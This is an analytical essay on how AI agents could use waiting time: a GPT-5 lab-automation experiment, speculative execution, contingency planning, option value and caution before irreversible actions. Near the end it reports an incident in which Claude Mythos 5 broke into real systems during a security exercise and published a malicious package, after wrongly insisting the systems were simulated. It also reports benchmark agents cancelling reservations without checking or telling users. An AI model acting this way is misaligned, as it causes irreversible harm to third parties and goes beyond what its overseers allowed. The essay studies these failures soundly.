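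The best recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, 40 per cent less than the previous record of $698, and produced 27 per cent more protein per litre. The previous record came from *Design-driven optimization of low-cost reagent formulations*, a 2025 study from Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford University. Smith and colleagues compared their results with that study's published figures, so differences between the two laboratories may account for some of the improvement.

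The first round contained about a quarter of all the recipes. The bandit policy would have started with only about 180 trials, because the agent has the least information at the beginning. But the first round also helped people fix the equipment. Early copies of the same recipe varied by more than 40 per cent, and GPT-5 commented on this in its notes. Ginkgo's staff then changed several of the chemical stocks, which reduced the typical variation to 17 per cent.

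Six incubations of 20 hours add up to five days, so incubation explains very little of the six months. Much of the remaining time probably went on running the plates, obtaining chemicals and improving the procedure. Equipment was sometimes scarce, and incubations occasionally lasted 30 hours because the laboratory was busy.

Running so many trials also changed what each trial measured, because the small wells let in less oxygen than the two-millilitre tubes that Smith and colleagues used for the final comparison. The $422 recipe produced 3.04 grams per litre in tubes but only 0.29 in wells, the lowest well yield of the six best recipes. The team found this recipe only because they retested a varied selection of promising recipes in tubes by hand.

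### Who decided what

Reshma Shetty, a co-founder of Ginkgo, told Buntz that people chose the scientific problem, the objective and the experimental limits (*A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, 2026). They also wrote the robots' protocols, loaded the materials, redesigned the DNA and improved the cell extract.

GPT-5 chose the ingredients and their amounts within those limits, interpreted the results and proposed hypotheses. It also suggested more than 20 new chemicals, several of which were used in the best recipes.

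Only two of the 480 plates had fundamental design flaws. In one, GPT-5 tried to make room for extra ingredients by overriding a fixed volume. In the other, it made a unit conversion error, and every well received only glucose and ribose. This error rate applies to designs that had already passed the automatic check. Smith and colleagues had GPT-5 write twice as many designs as they needed because some would fail the check.

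### Better thought or more trials?

Jewett's laboratory had tested 1,231 recipes by hand, while GPT-5 had 29,527 attempts, about 24 times as many. If both had picked recipes at random and quality followed a bell curve, the best of 1,231 would be about 3.3 standard deviations above average, and the best of 29,527 about 4.1. More attempts alone could therefore produce some improvement, though neither searched at random. In *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*, its summary of an interview with Ginkgo's chief executive, Jason Kelly, the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital attributes the result to continuous experimentation rather than superior intelligence.

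The largest improvement came in round 4, even though that round had fewer than half as many recipes as round 1. GPT-5 received Jewett's paper, new tools and better materials at the same time, so nobody can separate their effects. Buntz reports that Jewett described the winning recipe as "broadly similar" to his own.

The best evidence for GPT-5's reasoning is a suggestion it made before it saw that paper. It identified nucleoside triphosphates, the building blocks of RNA, as the source of much of the cost, and suggested replacing them with cheaper monophosphates. Jewett's laboratory had made the same change, which was central to its savings. GPT-5 may have learned the idea from older papers, but it still picked out a good one without being given the answer.

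The costs also show how much depended on people. The reported price and yield imply that the winning mixture cost about $1,283 per litre, $393 less than Jewett's at $1,676. Cell extract and DNA made up more than 90 per cent of the cost of Jewett's mixture, so the other ingredients can't have contributed more than $168 of the saving. Most of it must have come from using less extract and DNA. Smith and colleagues list the lower amounts as standard for their reactions, so people appear to have set them. GPT-5's main contribution was probably to help get more protein out of this leaner mixture.

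Thinking more about which designs to run made no clear difference. In the first three rounds, a second language model acted as a senior scientist and scored GPT-5's designs before the team chose which to test. The best recipes came from both high-scoring and low-scoring designs, and costs kept falling in rounds 4 and 5, when the team selected valid designs without scoring them. This may only mean that the second model was a poor judge.

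The result may also be specific to one protein. Smith and colleagues tried one of their best recipes on 12 other proteins. Six appeared clearly in a standard laboratory test, and a different test detected nine.

To separate the effect of thought from the effect of running many trials, a laboratory would have to give people, GPT-5 and a simple search algorithm the same robots, materials and number of trials. *AI杀入科学家“主场”！OpenAI智能体将挑战人类蛋白质设计，原定“人机大战”临时改赛制*, a Chinese news report by 张 from September 2026, reports that Jewett asked who would win if people had robots too. The question led Ginkgo to organise a contest between OpenAI's agents and human scientists, with robots testing both sides' recipes. It was due to run from mid-October to the end of 2026, starting with the same green protein and then moving to two harder ones.

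## Working ahead while waiting for results

An agent can't run its trials in parallel when it needs each result to choose the next trial. But it can guess the pending result, do the next piece of work based on that guess, and check the guess when the result arrives. Computer engineers call this speculative execution.

They developed it for processors. A program often reaches a branch, where the next instruction depends on a value that the processor is still fetching from memory. A simple processor stops until the value arrives. A speculative one keeps going:

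1. It predicts which way the branch will go, usually from which way it went before.
2. It carries out the instructions on the predicted path but doesn't make their results permanent.
3. When the value arrives, it keeps the results if the prediction was right. Otherwise it discards them and returns to the branch.

*TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) traces part of this design to an algorithm Robert Tomasulo published in 1967, which lets a processor run each instruction as soon as its inputs are ready. A component called the reorder buffer then makes the results permanent in the program's original order.

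Guessing can replace missing information, but not missing material such as the product of an earlier reaction.

### What a correct guess saves

If an agent guesses correctly with probability *p*, then

expected saving = *p* × min(*W*, *A*)

*W* is the feedback delay and *A* is the time the work done ahead would otherwise take. Suppose a biologist is waiting seven days for a cell culture and is 70 per cent sure of the result.

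| Work done ahead | Time the work takes | Expected saving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planning the next experiment at human speed | 1 day | 17 hours |
| The same planning at *s* = 1,000 | 86 seconds | 1 minute |
| Ordering a chemical | 4 days | 2.8 days |
| Growing the next culture | 7 days | 4.9 days |
| Running a month-long study | 30 days | 4.9 days |

A fast mind saves very little time by thinking ahead while it waits for a result, because it could do the same thinking almost instantly once the result arrived. It saves far more time by guessing the result and using that guess to start slow physical work early.

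Software agents show a similar effect on a scale of seconds. *AOSpec* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,921 recorded runs of language model agents using a computer's command line. An agent can guess its next command and start running it while the model is still writing it. When the model took 20 milliseconds per token, the largest possible overlap between writing and running was 43.3 per cent. At 1 millisecond per token it was 25.7 per cent, because the model finished writing before the command had got far.

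Starting commands up to five steps early raised the limit to 65.2 per cent at the faster speed. But if the agent has to guess every step in between, one wrong guess makes the whole chain wrong. The predicted chain was right 20.9 per cent of the time for one step, 2.4 per cent for three and 1.2 per cent for five.

Ye, Ahuja and colleagues (2025), in *Speculative Actions*, compared short and long chains mathematically. Their basic method guesses one step ahead and doesn't guess again until the step it started early has finished. Over a long task it can save at most a fraction *p* / (1 + *p*) of the time, which is half even if every guess is right. An agent that keeps guessing further ahead can save *p* × (1 − 1/*r*), where *r* is the number of guesses it can make during one real step. The extra cost, as a multiple of the normal cost, is about

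(1 − *p*) × (*r* − 1) / 2 + *p*

With *p* = 0.55 and *r* = 10, the agent saves 50 per cent of the time and spends an extra 2.6 times the normal cost. Raising *r* to 1,000 increases the time saved only to 55 per cent, but increases the extra spending to 225 times the normal cost. Nearly all of that money goes on steps far down the chain, even though the agent guesses ten steps in a row correctly only about once in 400 attempts. A fast mind would therefore have to limit how far ahead it works.

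### Preparing for every result

In contingency planning, the agent prepares a response to every likely result, then a response to every likely result of each response, and so on. This way, it doesn't have to rely on predicting a single result. With three possible results at each wait, five waits produce 3⁵ = 243 complete plans, of which the agent will use one.

Suppose each plan takes an hour of human-speed thought. The table shows how many waits ahead a mind could plan during a one-week wait.

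| Speed ratio | Hours of thought in a week | Waits fully covered | Plans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 168 | 4 | 81 |
| 10 | 1,680 | 6 | 729 |
| 1,000 | 168,000 | 10 | 59,049 |
| 1,000,000 | 168 million | 17 | 129 million |

With three possible outcomes per wait, ten times more thought lets a planner work ahead through only about two more waits, because 3² is 9. With ten possible outcomes, it would cover one more.

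A fast mind also has less use for a complete set of responses. At *s* = 1,000, it could write the one plan it needed 3.6 seconds after each result arrived. The tree mainly helps with decisions the mind must make before the result, such as which experiment to start with and which materials to order. It also helps when something else, such as an automatic telescope observing overnight, will carry out the plan without being able to get a new one.

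### Choosing which branches to prepare

Most trees contain many branches that almost certainly won't matter. If the three outcomes at each wait have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the most likely plan covers 17 per cent of the probability, and the 41 most likely of the 243 plans together cover 80 per cent.

*Just-In-Case Scheduling* (Drummond, Bresina and Swanson, 1994) describes an early method that worked on this principle. The program starts with an ordinary schedule, finds the point where it is most likely to break, and adds an alternative schedule for that break. It then repeats the process on the enlarged schedule. Swanson, Bresina and Drummond (1994) reported that the method performed extremely well for an automatic telescope. A related method, in *Optimal Limited Contingency Planning* (Meuleau and Smith, 2012), limits the number of branches and searches for the best plan within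 that limit. The algorithm can do this without listing every possible plan, but Meuleau and Smith tested it only on simple cases.

Probability alone is a poor guide to which outcomes to prepare for when some matter much more than others. Suppose a laboratory has a 60 per cent chance of a result for which preparation would save an hour, and a 2 per cent chance of a freezer failure that would destroy samples that took a year to collect. On average, preparing for the likely result saves 0.6 hours, while having a spare freezer ready saves about a week.

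Chen and colleagues found that only 17 per cent of software agents' commands lasted a second or more, but these took up 97 per cent of the total time spent running commands. They therefore ranked possible results by their probability multiplied by the time at stake. In tests on two combinations of agent and model, this ranking hid 60.5 seconds of waiting per task, compared with 47.6 seconds for ranking by probability alone and 39.4 for ranking by time alone.

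Ye and colleagues proved that the agent should choose which guesses to prepare for by starting with the one it is most confident in, then adding the next most likely as long as the extra chance of being right is worth more than the extra resources used. For example, suppose a correct guess saves five days, preparing for each guess uses resources worth 0.8 days of delay, and three guesses have probabilities of 50, 20 and 10 per cent. Preparing for them would save an average of 2.5 days, 1 day and half a day respectively, so the agent should prepare for the first two and skip the third.

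### Preparations that suit many results

Some preparations are useful whatever the result. Suppose a biologist's experiment has three possible results, with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, and each calls for a different next experiment. Setting up the most likely next experiment would save five days if the guess is right, or 2.5 days on average. But if all three next experiments need the same fresh cells, which take three days to grow, the biologist can grow the cells now and save three days for certain.

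General preparations are also more likely to remain useful after a surprise. If each wait has a 10 per cent chance of producing a result that nobody listed, the chance of at least one such result within five waits is 41 per cent. An unlisted result makes the detailed plans for later steps useless, but the cells will probably still be useful. This advantage disappears when the possible next steps have nothing in common, and the only way to save time is then to guess which step will be needed.

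AOSpec uses the same idea to avoid predicting long chains. It predicts one slow command that the agent will probably need later, such as a long test, and runs it early on a private copy of the files. When the agent reaches that command, AOSpec uses the stored result if the files haven't changed since the copy. The agent can take any steps before the command as long as they only read files. With 32 guesses allowed, Chen and colleagues correctly predicted the command ten steps ahead 7.7 per cent of the time. This suggests that a future step can be easier to predict than the steps leading to it, though the extra guesses mean the figure isn't directly comparable with the 1.2 per cent for five-step chains.

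### Experiments with language model agents

Language model agents often take similar steps in a similar order, which makes them easier to predict. *Aegis* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) maps the steps needed for a set of customer-service tasks in online retail. In every task, looking up the customer's profile led to looking up the order history.

Ye and colleagues paired a slow model, which made the real decisions, with a fast one that guessed them. In their chess test, GPT-5 reasoned at length about one player's move while a second copy of GPT-5, set to reason less, guessed the move. The opponent immediately began analysing a reply to each guess. With three guesses per move, one was right 54.7 per cent of the time, and play took 19.5 per cent less time on average over five runs.

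With that accuracy, the formula for one-step guessing gives a maximum saving of 35 per cent. The real saving was smaller, partly because guessing takes time and a correct guess saves little time when the next position is easy. Ye and colleagues also tested a simulated shop, where the fast model correctly guessed 22 to 38 per cent of the database lookups that a customer's next message would require. It needed two or three seconds per guess, while a typical customer might spend 30 seconds typing. In a test with Wikipedia searches, accuracy reached 46 per cent. They reported accuracy rather than time savings for the shop and Wikipedia tests, so the evidence for a 20 per cent saving comes from chess.

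In *Speculate with Memory*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2026) used a guessing model to predict the environment's reply while the real one was pending. The main model starts its next round of thinking from that prediction, and the system keeps the thinking only if the real reply matches. To improve the predictions, they gave the guessing model records of earlier tasks, including its own mistakes. On ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, its accuracy rose from 16.3 to 40.0 per cent. Adding the records of mistakes to those of earlier tasks accounted for 14.8 percentage points of the gain.

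ALFWorld responds almost instantly, so Li and colleagues used the models' measured speeds to calculate what would happen if each response took longer, as it would for a household robot.

| Delay before each reply | Time saved per correct guess | Overall speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 seconds | 0.3 seconds | 1.003 |
| 5 seconds | 2.2 seconds | 1.085 |
| 10 seconds | 4.4 seconds | 1.128 |
| 20 seconds | 5.5 seconds | 1.095 |

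The relative gain from guessing the reply peaks when the delay is about ten seconds. At short delays, the reply often arrives before the guess is ready. At long delays, the guess is ready in time but saves at most the next round of thinking, which typically took 4.5 seconds. If the reply took a week, as with a cell culture, saving those few seconds would make no practical difference.

A third approach has the same model do the task and predict its own next tool call. In *Speculate While You Reason*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that small models were poor at predicting what a larger model from the same family would do. On one set of search questions, the better of two small models predicted the larger model's exact next call 14.7 per cent of the time, while the larger model predicted its own 25.3 per cent of the time. They then trained the larger model alternately on doing its tasks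 and on predicting its next call. Across five sets of tasks, this training raised average prediction accuracy from 44.1 to 61.2 per cent for one model and from 48.9 to 66.3 per cent for another. Task success also rose slightly. But when they trained a model on search questions and tested it on customer service, it predicted its own calls better but completed fewer tasks.

A guess made later in the model's reasoning is much more reliable, but it leaves less time for the tool to run before the reasoning ends. In *SPORK*, Bai, Lv and colleagues (2026) asked a model to predict its own next tool call at different points in its reasoning. On a set of research questions, it predicted the exact call 7.6 per cent of the time at the start, 61.0 per cent after four-fifths of the reasoning, and 97.5 per cent at the end. SPORK starts the predicted call at the first point where the model seems confident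 enough, which cut the median time per question by 10 per cent.

### What wrong guesses cost

An agent can safely discard a wrong guess only if the work based on it has changed nothing outside the agent. Thinking about an imagined reply or reading a web page meets this condition, but placing an order or sending a message doesn't. Li and colleagues therefore let their system start only read-only actions from a fixed list, and Ji and colleagues exclude anything that alters outside records unless the system has further safeguards.

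TomasuLLM, which speeds up coding agents, can do a wider range of work early because it runs each predicted command in a private copy of the agent's files. It applies the resulting changes to the real files only if the agent later asks for the same command and the files the command read are still current. The system won't run a command early if it can't contain the effects, as when the command sends a message over a network. Yu and colleagues checked 4,010 records and found no case in which the system had wrongly accepted an early result.

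Ye and colleagues made one exception, letting a fast model adjust a setting on a live computer every second while a slower model worked out a better value, which then overwrote the fast model's. Together, the two models reached the best setting in 10 to 15 seconds, compared with about 200 for the slow model alone. A bad guess affected the computer only until the next adjustment.

Discarding a result may not undo every effect of computing it. In 2018, researchers revealed a security flaw called Spectre, which affected most processors that used speculative execution. The processors correctly threw away the results of wrong guesses, but the discarded work had changed which data sat in fast memory. An attacker could measure those changes to work out private information.

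Wrong guesses also use computing power. TomasuLLM made agents 1.27 to 1.35 times as fast on three sets of coding tasks, but used about 2.1 seconds of extra computation for each second it saved. It accepted 42 per cent of its early results, and Yu and colleagues estimate that it would stop saving time if that share fell to about 20 per cent. Li and colleagues put the break-even accuracy for their method at only about 5 per cent, because their guessing model needs far less computing power than the main one.

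In a laboratory, a wrong guess uses up materials and equipment. Suppose the biologist's next culture costs £500 and each day saved is worth £200. Starting it seven days early saves £1,400 if the guess is right and wastes £500 if it is wrong, so it is worthwhile if the guess has more than a 26 per cent chance of being right. This calculation assumes the laboratory can buy more cells. If the culture would use up the last of a patient's tissue sample, the loss from a wrong guess would be much greater than £500.

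## Deliberating before actions that cannot be undone

An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects, or if undoing them would be prohibitively difficult or expensive. For example, if a biologist wastes the last of a patient's tissue sample on a wrong guess, more thinking can't bring it back. Pausing before such an action can help because useful information may be on its way, and more thought may reveal a flaw in the plan. A mind that thinks faster can find the flaw sooner, but it still has to wait just as long for the information.

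### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists call the value of being able to postpone a decision "option value". *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a firm that can build a factory for $800, which it can't recover afterwards. The factory will make one widget a year forever at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 now, and next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal probability. The firm discounts future income at 10 per cent a year.

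If the firm builds now, its expected income is worth $1,100 today, for a profit of $300. If it waits a year and builds only if the price rises, the plan is worth $386. Waiting is therefore better by $86, even though building now would be profitable.

Delay alone lowers the plan's value. If the firm waited but had to decide without seeing the new price, the plan would be worth only $273. Seeing the price raises its value to $386, because the firm can avoid building a factory that would lose money.

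Economists measure option value in two ways. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, identified the first in 1974 while studying whether to develop or preserve wild land. It is now called quasi-option value, and the OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. In a 1994 book, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck measured the second, which is the net gain from being able to postpone the commitment. Fisher argued in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) that the two are equivalent. Traeger explains in *What's the Option?* (2013) that they differ, and credits a 2005 paper by Mensink and Requate with showing this.

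For the factory, the quasi-option value is nearly $114 and the Dixit-Pindyck value is $86. Confusing them can lead to a bad decision. A firm that compared its $300 profit from building now with the $114 alone would build now. Traeger's rule also adds the $273 the firm could earn by building later without new information. The total is $386, which is more than $300, so under this rule the firm should wait.

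Waiting isn't always right. Fisher points out that postponing has value only if the decision maker learns something in the meantime. Pindyck calculates that the firm should build at once if the factory costs less than $642, because the year of income lost by waiting then outweighs the risk of a low price. Sometimes waiting is itself irreversible, as when a competitor is about to enter a market with room for only one firm.

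A faster mind would face the same choice, though it might try to predict the price instead of waiting to see it. But a perfect forecast today would raise the plan's value only from $386 to $400, because the firm can already avoid the bad outcome by waiting. Prediction is worth much more when waiting is expensive or impossible.

### When to stop thinking

Suppose that thinking about a decision for *t* subjective hours improves its expected result by

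*V*(1 − e^(−*t*/*k*))

Here *V* is the most that thought could add, and *k* measures how long the thinking takes. The first *k* hours provide 63 per cent of *V*, and the next *k* hours provide another 23 per cent. Each wall-clock hour of delay costs *c*. Since *t* subjective hours take *t*/*s* hours by the clock, the net gain is

*V*(1 − e^(−*t*/*k*)) − *ct*/*s*

The mind should stop when the next moment of thought would add exactly as much as it costs in delay. That happens when (*V*/*k*)e^(−*t*/*k*) = *c*/*s*, which gives

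*t* = *k* ln(*sV*/(*kc*))

If *sV* is smaller than *kc*, the mind should act at once.

The table applies the formula to an ordinary decision, where delay costs £100 an hour, and an emergency, where it costs £1 million an hour. In both, thought could add at most £100,000 and *k* is 10 hours.

| Speed ratio | Ordinary decision: subjective time | By the clock | Emergency: subjective time | By the clock |
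| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 46 hours | 46 hours | None | None |
| 1,000 | 115 hours | 6.9 minutes | 23 hours | 83 seconds |
| 1,000,000 | 184 hours | 0.7 seconds | 92 hours | 0.3 seconds |

Once a mind has any reason to deliberate, making it a thousand times faster adds only *k* ln 1,000, or about 7*k*, to its subjective thinking time. The increase is 69 hours in both decisions. Raising the stakes *V* a hundredfold adds only about 4.6*k*.

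The pause, measured in clock time, is longest when *s* = e × *kc*/*V* (e ≈ 2.718). In the emergency, a person should act on reflex, and a mind should deliberate only if *s* is above 100. The pause peaks at 2.2 minutes when *s* is 272, then shrinks as *s* increases. In the ordinary decision, the pause is longest at a speed below human speed, so any speed-up over a human shortens it. A very fast mind might therefore look impulsive to people even when it is being more careful than they are.

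The figure of 7*k* depends on the assumption that the benefit of further thought falls off exponentially. If the total benefit of thinking for time *t* is instead *Vt*/(*t* + *k*), the benefit of further thought falls off more slowly, and the best *t* is √(*sVk*/*c*) − *k*. A person should then think about the ordinary decision for 90 hours, and a mind at *s* = 1,000 should think for about 3,150 subjective hours, or 35 times as long. The fast mind would still finish in a little over three hours of clock time.

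The formula also counts only the delay from thinking, not the expense of computing. If each subjective hour costs £1 in computing, the mind should never spend more than 92 subjective hours on either decision, however fast it is.

Outside information can matter more than any of this. Suppose a laboratory report due in a week would improve the ordinary decision by £30,000. Waiting for it costs £16,800, so both a person and a fast mind should wait. The fast mind would either act within minutes or wait as long as a person would, depending on whether useful information was coming.

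### The optimizer's curse

More thought can make a decision worse, although the stopping rule assumes otherwise. This can happen if a mind uses the time to compare more options and then takes the one with the highest estimate. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the option chosen this way turns out worse than estimated on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. As with a long list of candidate experiments, the top option is likely to be one whose estimate is too high.

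Suppose every option is worth the same and each estimate has a standard error of 1. According to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, the option with the highest estimate will look about 0.85 better than it is if there are three options, and about 2 better if there are 30. The same calculation gives 3.2 for 1,000 options and 4.9 for a million, which only a fast mind could assess one by one.

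Real differences between options reduce the disappointment, though less than Smith and Winkler first thought. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their figures after a reader found an error in their simulation. With three options spaced one standard error apart, the corrected expected disappointment is 0.54, up from the original 0.22, and the decision maker picks the best option 73 per cent of the time. At three standard errors apart, the expected disappointment falls to 0.07.

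For irreversible acts, the curse can make extra thought harmful. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0, every possible action is worth −1, and each estimate has a standard error of 1. A mind that assesses one action has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it is worthwhile. The chance that at least one action looks worthwhile rises to 40 per cent if the mind assesses three actions, and to 99 per cent if it assesses 30.

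Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as uncertain and combine it with what the decision maker knew beforehand. If options of this kind have an average value of *m* and a standard deviation of τ, and an estimate has a standard error of σ, then in the simplest case

revised estimate = *m* + (estimate − *m*) × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Suppose *m* is 40 and τ is 10. A careful study gives plan A an estimated value of 55, with a standard error of 5, and a rough study gives plan B 65, with a standard error of 20. The revised estimates are 52 for A and 45 for B, so the mind should choose A. If all the estimates were equally noisy, the correction would not change their order, but the revised estimates could still be too low to justify carrying out any of the plans.

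The same problem arises when companies test product changes on some of their users and launch those that appear to work best. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) report that such experiments often overstate the benefits, and propose a correction of this type.

Some readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* were unsure how to choose *m* and τ in practice. This is a serious problem for a new kind of action with no track record. Another reader suggested examining the leading options most closely and trying to show that they are worse than they look. A fast mind could do a lot of this, but the checks must be independent of any simulation that produced the estimates.

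### Driving on Mars

Operators of NASA's Mars rovers already plan at length between commands. A radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, so nobody can steer a rover directly. Operators usually send instructions once per Martian day, which lasts about 24 hours and 40 minutes. Before each transmission, scientists and engineers study the latest images, choose targets, simulate the rover's movements and set conditions under which it must stop. A mind at *s* = 1,000 would have as much time to think between commands if its results came back every 89 seconds.

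Most mistakes delay the team by about a day, but driving into soft sand can strand a rover permanently. When the rover Opportunity got stuck in April 2005, engineers recreated the conditions on Earth and practised with a test rover. They freed Opportunity after about five weeks.

Its twin, Spirit, broke through a crust into loose sand in May 2009. Engineers tested escape manoeuvres on Earth for about six months before they tried to drive it out. A second of its six wheels failed during the attempt, and in January 2010 NASA announced that Spirit would stay where it was. The long preparation made sense because a wrong move could have dug the rover in deeper. But Spirit ran on solar power and winter was approaching, so the delay was risky too.

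NASA's rover planning is a limited precedent because planning by a large team is expensive. NASA has responded partly by moving some decisions onto the rovers, where feedback is fast. Newer rovers can choose their own path around rocks, while people still decide where they should go.

### What can be undone

An agent can't judge how carefully to deliberate unless it knows which of its actions are reversible. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set out three requirements for undoing an action exactly:

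- someone must have a full record of how things were before;
- the agent must already be able to restore that state without another person's help;
- nobody outside may have seen, received or acted on the change.

A sent message fails the last requirement, since deleting it doesn't make its readers forget it.

Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 software tools that AI agents can use into five classes. The 333 tools in class R0 generally only read information. The effects of R1 tools can be undone exactly, and those of R2 tools can be undone except for a small difference that the user accepts. R4, the most serious class, includes tools that send content to outsiders. It contains 115 tools, or 57 per cent of the 203 outside R0.

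The researchers made these draft ratings with AI assistance. Sufi later reviewed a sample, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, and rated 67 of 148 tools as harder to undo than the draft had, and six as easier.

Mistakes become harder to undo as people read, edit and build on the results, and even a good backup may stop being enough. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a saved copy of a file after someone else had edited it, they erased that person's work. Because people work at human speed, a fast mind has more time to notice a mistake before others act on it. Some email services let a sender cancel a message for up to 30 seconds, which at *s* = 1,000 is more than eight hours of thinking time.

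*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) argues that the reversibility of an agent's past actions limits how well it can adapt when a user changes a request midway. The proof follows almost directly from the definitions, but the advice to designers, to make more actions reversible and put off the irreversible ones, is still useful. For example, a travel agent should find a seat on the new flight before cancelling the old one.

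### How AI agents behave before irreversible acts

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language model agents check their assumptions before acting. In one task, a user asks the agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva. The search tool returns one reservation and a count showing that two match the name. The agent can open the second reservation with one more search, ask the user which to cancel, or cancel the one it has seen.

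Zhao and colleagues wrote 16 tasks like this and ran them on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, at three levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Opened the second record | Acted when two records matched | Acted when only one matched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 8% | 95% | 100% |
| Medium | 79% | 14% | 100% |
| High | 95% | 3% | 96% |

More reasoning led the model to check before acting, and it still acted when there was nothing to check. This matches the theory's recommendation for when thinking takes little time and an action can't be undone, although the table covers only one model. The benefit depended on a clear warning. When the search returned one record with a note that others might exist, more reasoning didn't make the model act less often.

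The researchers also tested 36 earlier agents. When the tool counted a second record, 23 of them acted in more than half of their runs, but only six did so when it listed both records. Three of the newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 Astra, always opened the counted record and never acted without asking. But when the tool returned the first match with no sign of another, these models acted in 93 to 100 per cent of runs. Zhao and colleagues prove that if an agent's tools return the same results whether there are one or two records, the agent will act equally often in both cases until it asks someone, however much it thinks.

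An agent has less reason to hesitate over an action it can reverse, and some agents acted more often when Zhao and colleagues gave them a way to undo it. In one version of the task, four of 13 earlier agents acted 21 to 44 percentage points more often. But 12 of the agents acted when the tool counted a second match, and 11 of those told the user about the other match in at most half of the runs in which they acted. An undo tool does little good if the person who could spot the mistake isn't told about the other match.

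*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of reasons to stop, including missing details, conflicting evidence and broken tools. It contains 263 pairs of tasks, and the tasks in each pair differ by a single change. The agent should complete one and decline or ask for clarification in the other. Of 17 models released before mid-2026, the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5 per cent of pairs. On average, the models were right 81 per cent of the time when they should have acted and 59 per cent when they should have stopped.

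Liu and colleagues found that models were about as careful in tasks that changed something as in tasks that only asked for a report. If the models had weighed the consequences of an error, they should have been more careful when making changes. In pairs where a model could do the task it was supposed to do, it correctly stopped in the other task 57 per cent of the time when the task involved a change and 59 per cent when it didn't. The test has weaknesses, since AI systems generated the tasks, another model judged the answers, and each agent tried each task only once. Some of the changes may also have been easy to undo.

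The agents also often acted in the wrong order. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In tasks where the reason to stop appeared only partway through, 74 per cent of failures were cases where the agent went ahead after a tool had already shown it that reason.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, blame the way developers train and test agents. Many tests give full marks to an agent that guesses a missing detail correctly, while an agent that takes extra steps to check may run out of steps and score nothing. In terms of the stopping rule, such tests penalise delay heavily and give little weight to avoiding mistakes. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by training agents under different scoring rules. They also found that an automatic check before each action blocked about 90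 per cent of hazardous actions while allowing 75 to 92 per cent of authorised tasks to go ahead.

Long reasoning also fails if it starts by assuming that nothing is at stake. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The instructions said that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours each. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it.

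Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic showed the same evidence piece by piece to separate copies of the model, the copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic first treated the incidents as closer to operational failures, but after further study concluded that the models had read the evidence in a biased way and had acted recklessly. A planner that assigns a 10 per cent chance to its surroundings being real should still count a tenth of the harm it would do if they were. Claude Mythos 5 instead noted several times that its next step would work whether or not the system was real.

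When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model admitted that it might cause harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. The newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the exercise was a simulation.

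## Asking and waiting for people

An agent that is unsure about an irreversible step can ask a person. The reply is an observation, like the result of an experiment, but getting it takes someone's attention as well as time. The reply may also be wrong. For example, if a model had asked the people running Anthropic's security exercises whether it had internet access, they would probably have wrongly said no.

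Asking a person a question has three drawbacks that thinking faster doesn't reduce. *LHAW* (2026), which tests AI agents on deliberately incomplete instructions, lists them: questions interrupt the person, hold up the work until the reply comes, and erode the person's trust if the agent asks too often.

### How long people take

The best data on waiting comes from coding agents. *TraceLab*, by Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, covers about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex between September 2025 and June 2026. The project's website, SyFI TraceLab, has updated figures for how long the agents waited for the person's next message.

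| Wait for the next message | Wall-clock time | Subjective time at *s* = 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median | 86 seconds | 24 hours |
| 90th percentile | 15 minutes | 10 days |
| 99th percentile | 11.2 hours | 15 months |
| Longest | 31 days | 85 years |

Only 4 to 5 per cent of the waits lasted more than an hour, but they made up about 90 per cent of the total waiting time. Most of the messages weren't answers to questions, and the developer may have been reading the agent's work or sleeping, so people might answer an urgent question sooner.

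Waiting for the person took 92.3 per cent of session time in Zhu and colleagues' data, and the model's writing and reasoning took 3.3 per cent. An infinitely fast model would therefore have shortened the sessions by only about 3 per cent. If each wait is capped at one hour, the person's share is still 64.3 per cent. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a sample of 13.5 million sessions with another coding agent, GitHub Copilot. In sessions with more than one user message, the user's idle time made up a median of 80.1 per cent of the session, compared with 13.7 per cent for the model.

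### Alternatives to waiting

Suppose a laboratory agent is 80 per cent sure which of two cell lines a biologist wants it to test. The test takes a week, and the biologist will answer a question in four hours. If the agent tests the wrong line without asking, it finds out only at the end and has to spend another week testing the right one.

| What the agent does | Average delay |
| --- | --- |
| Guesses and never asks | 34 hours |
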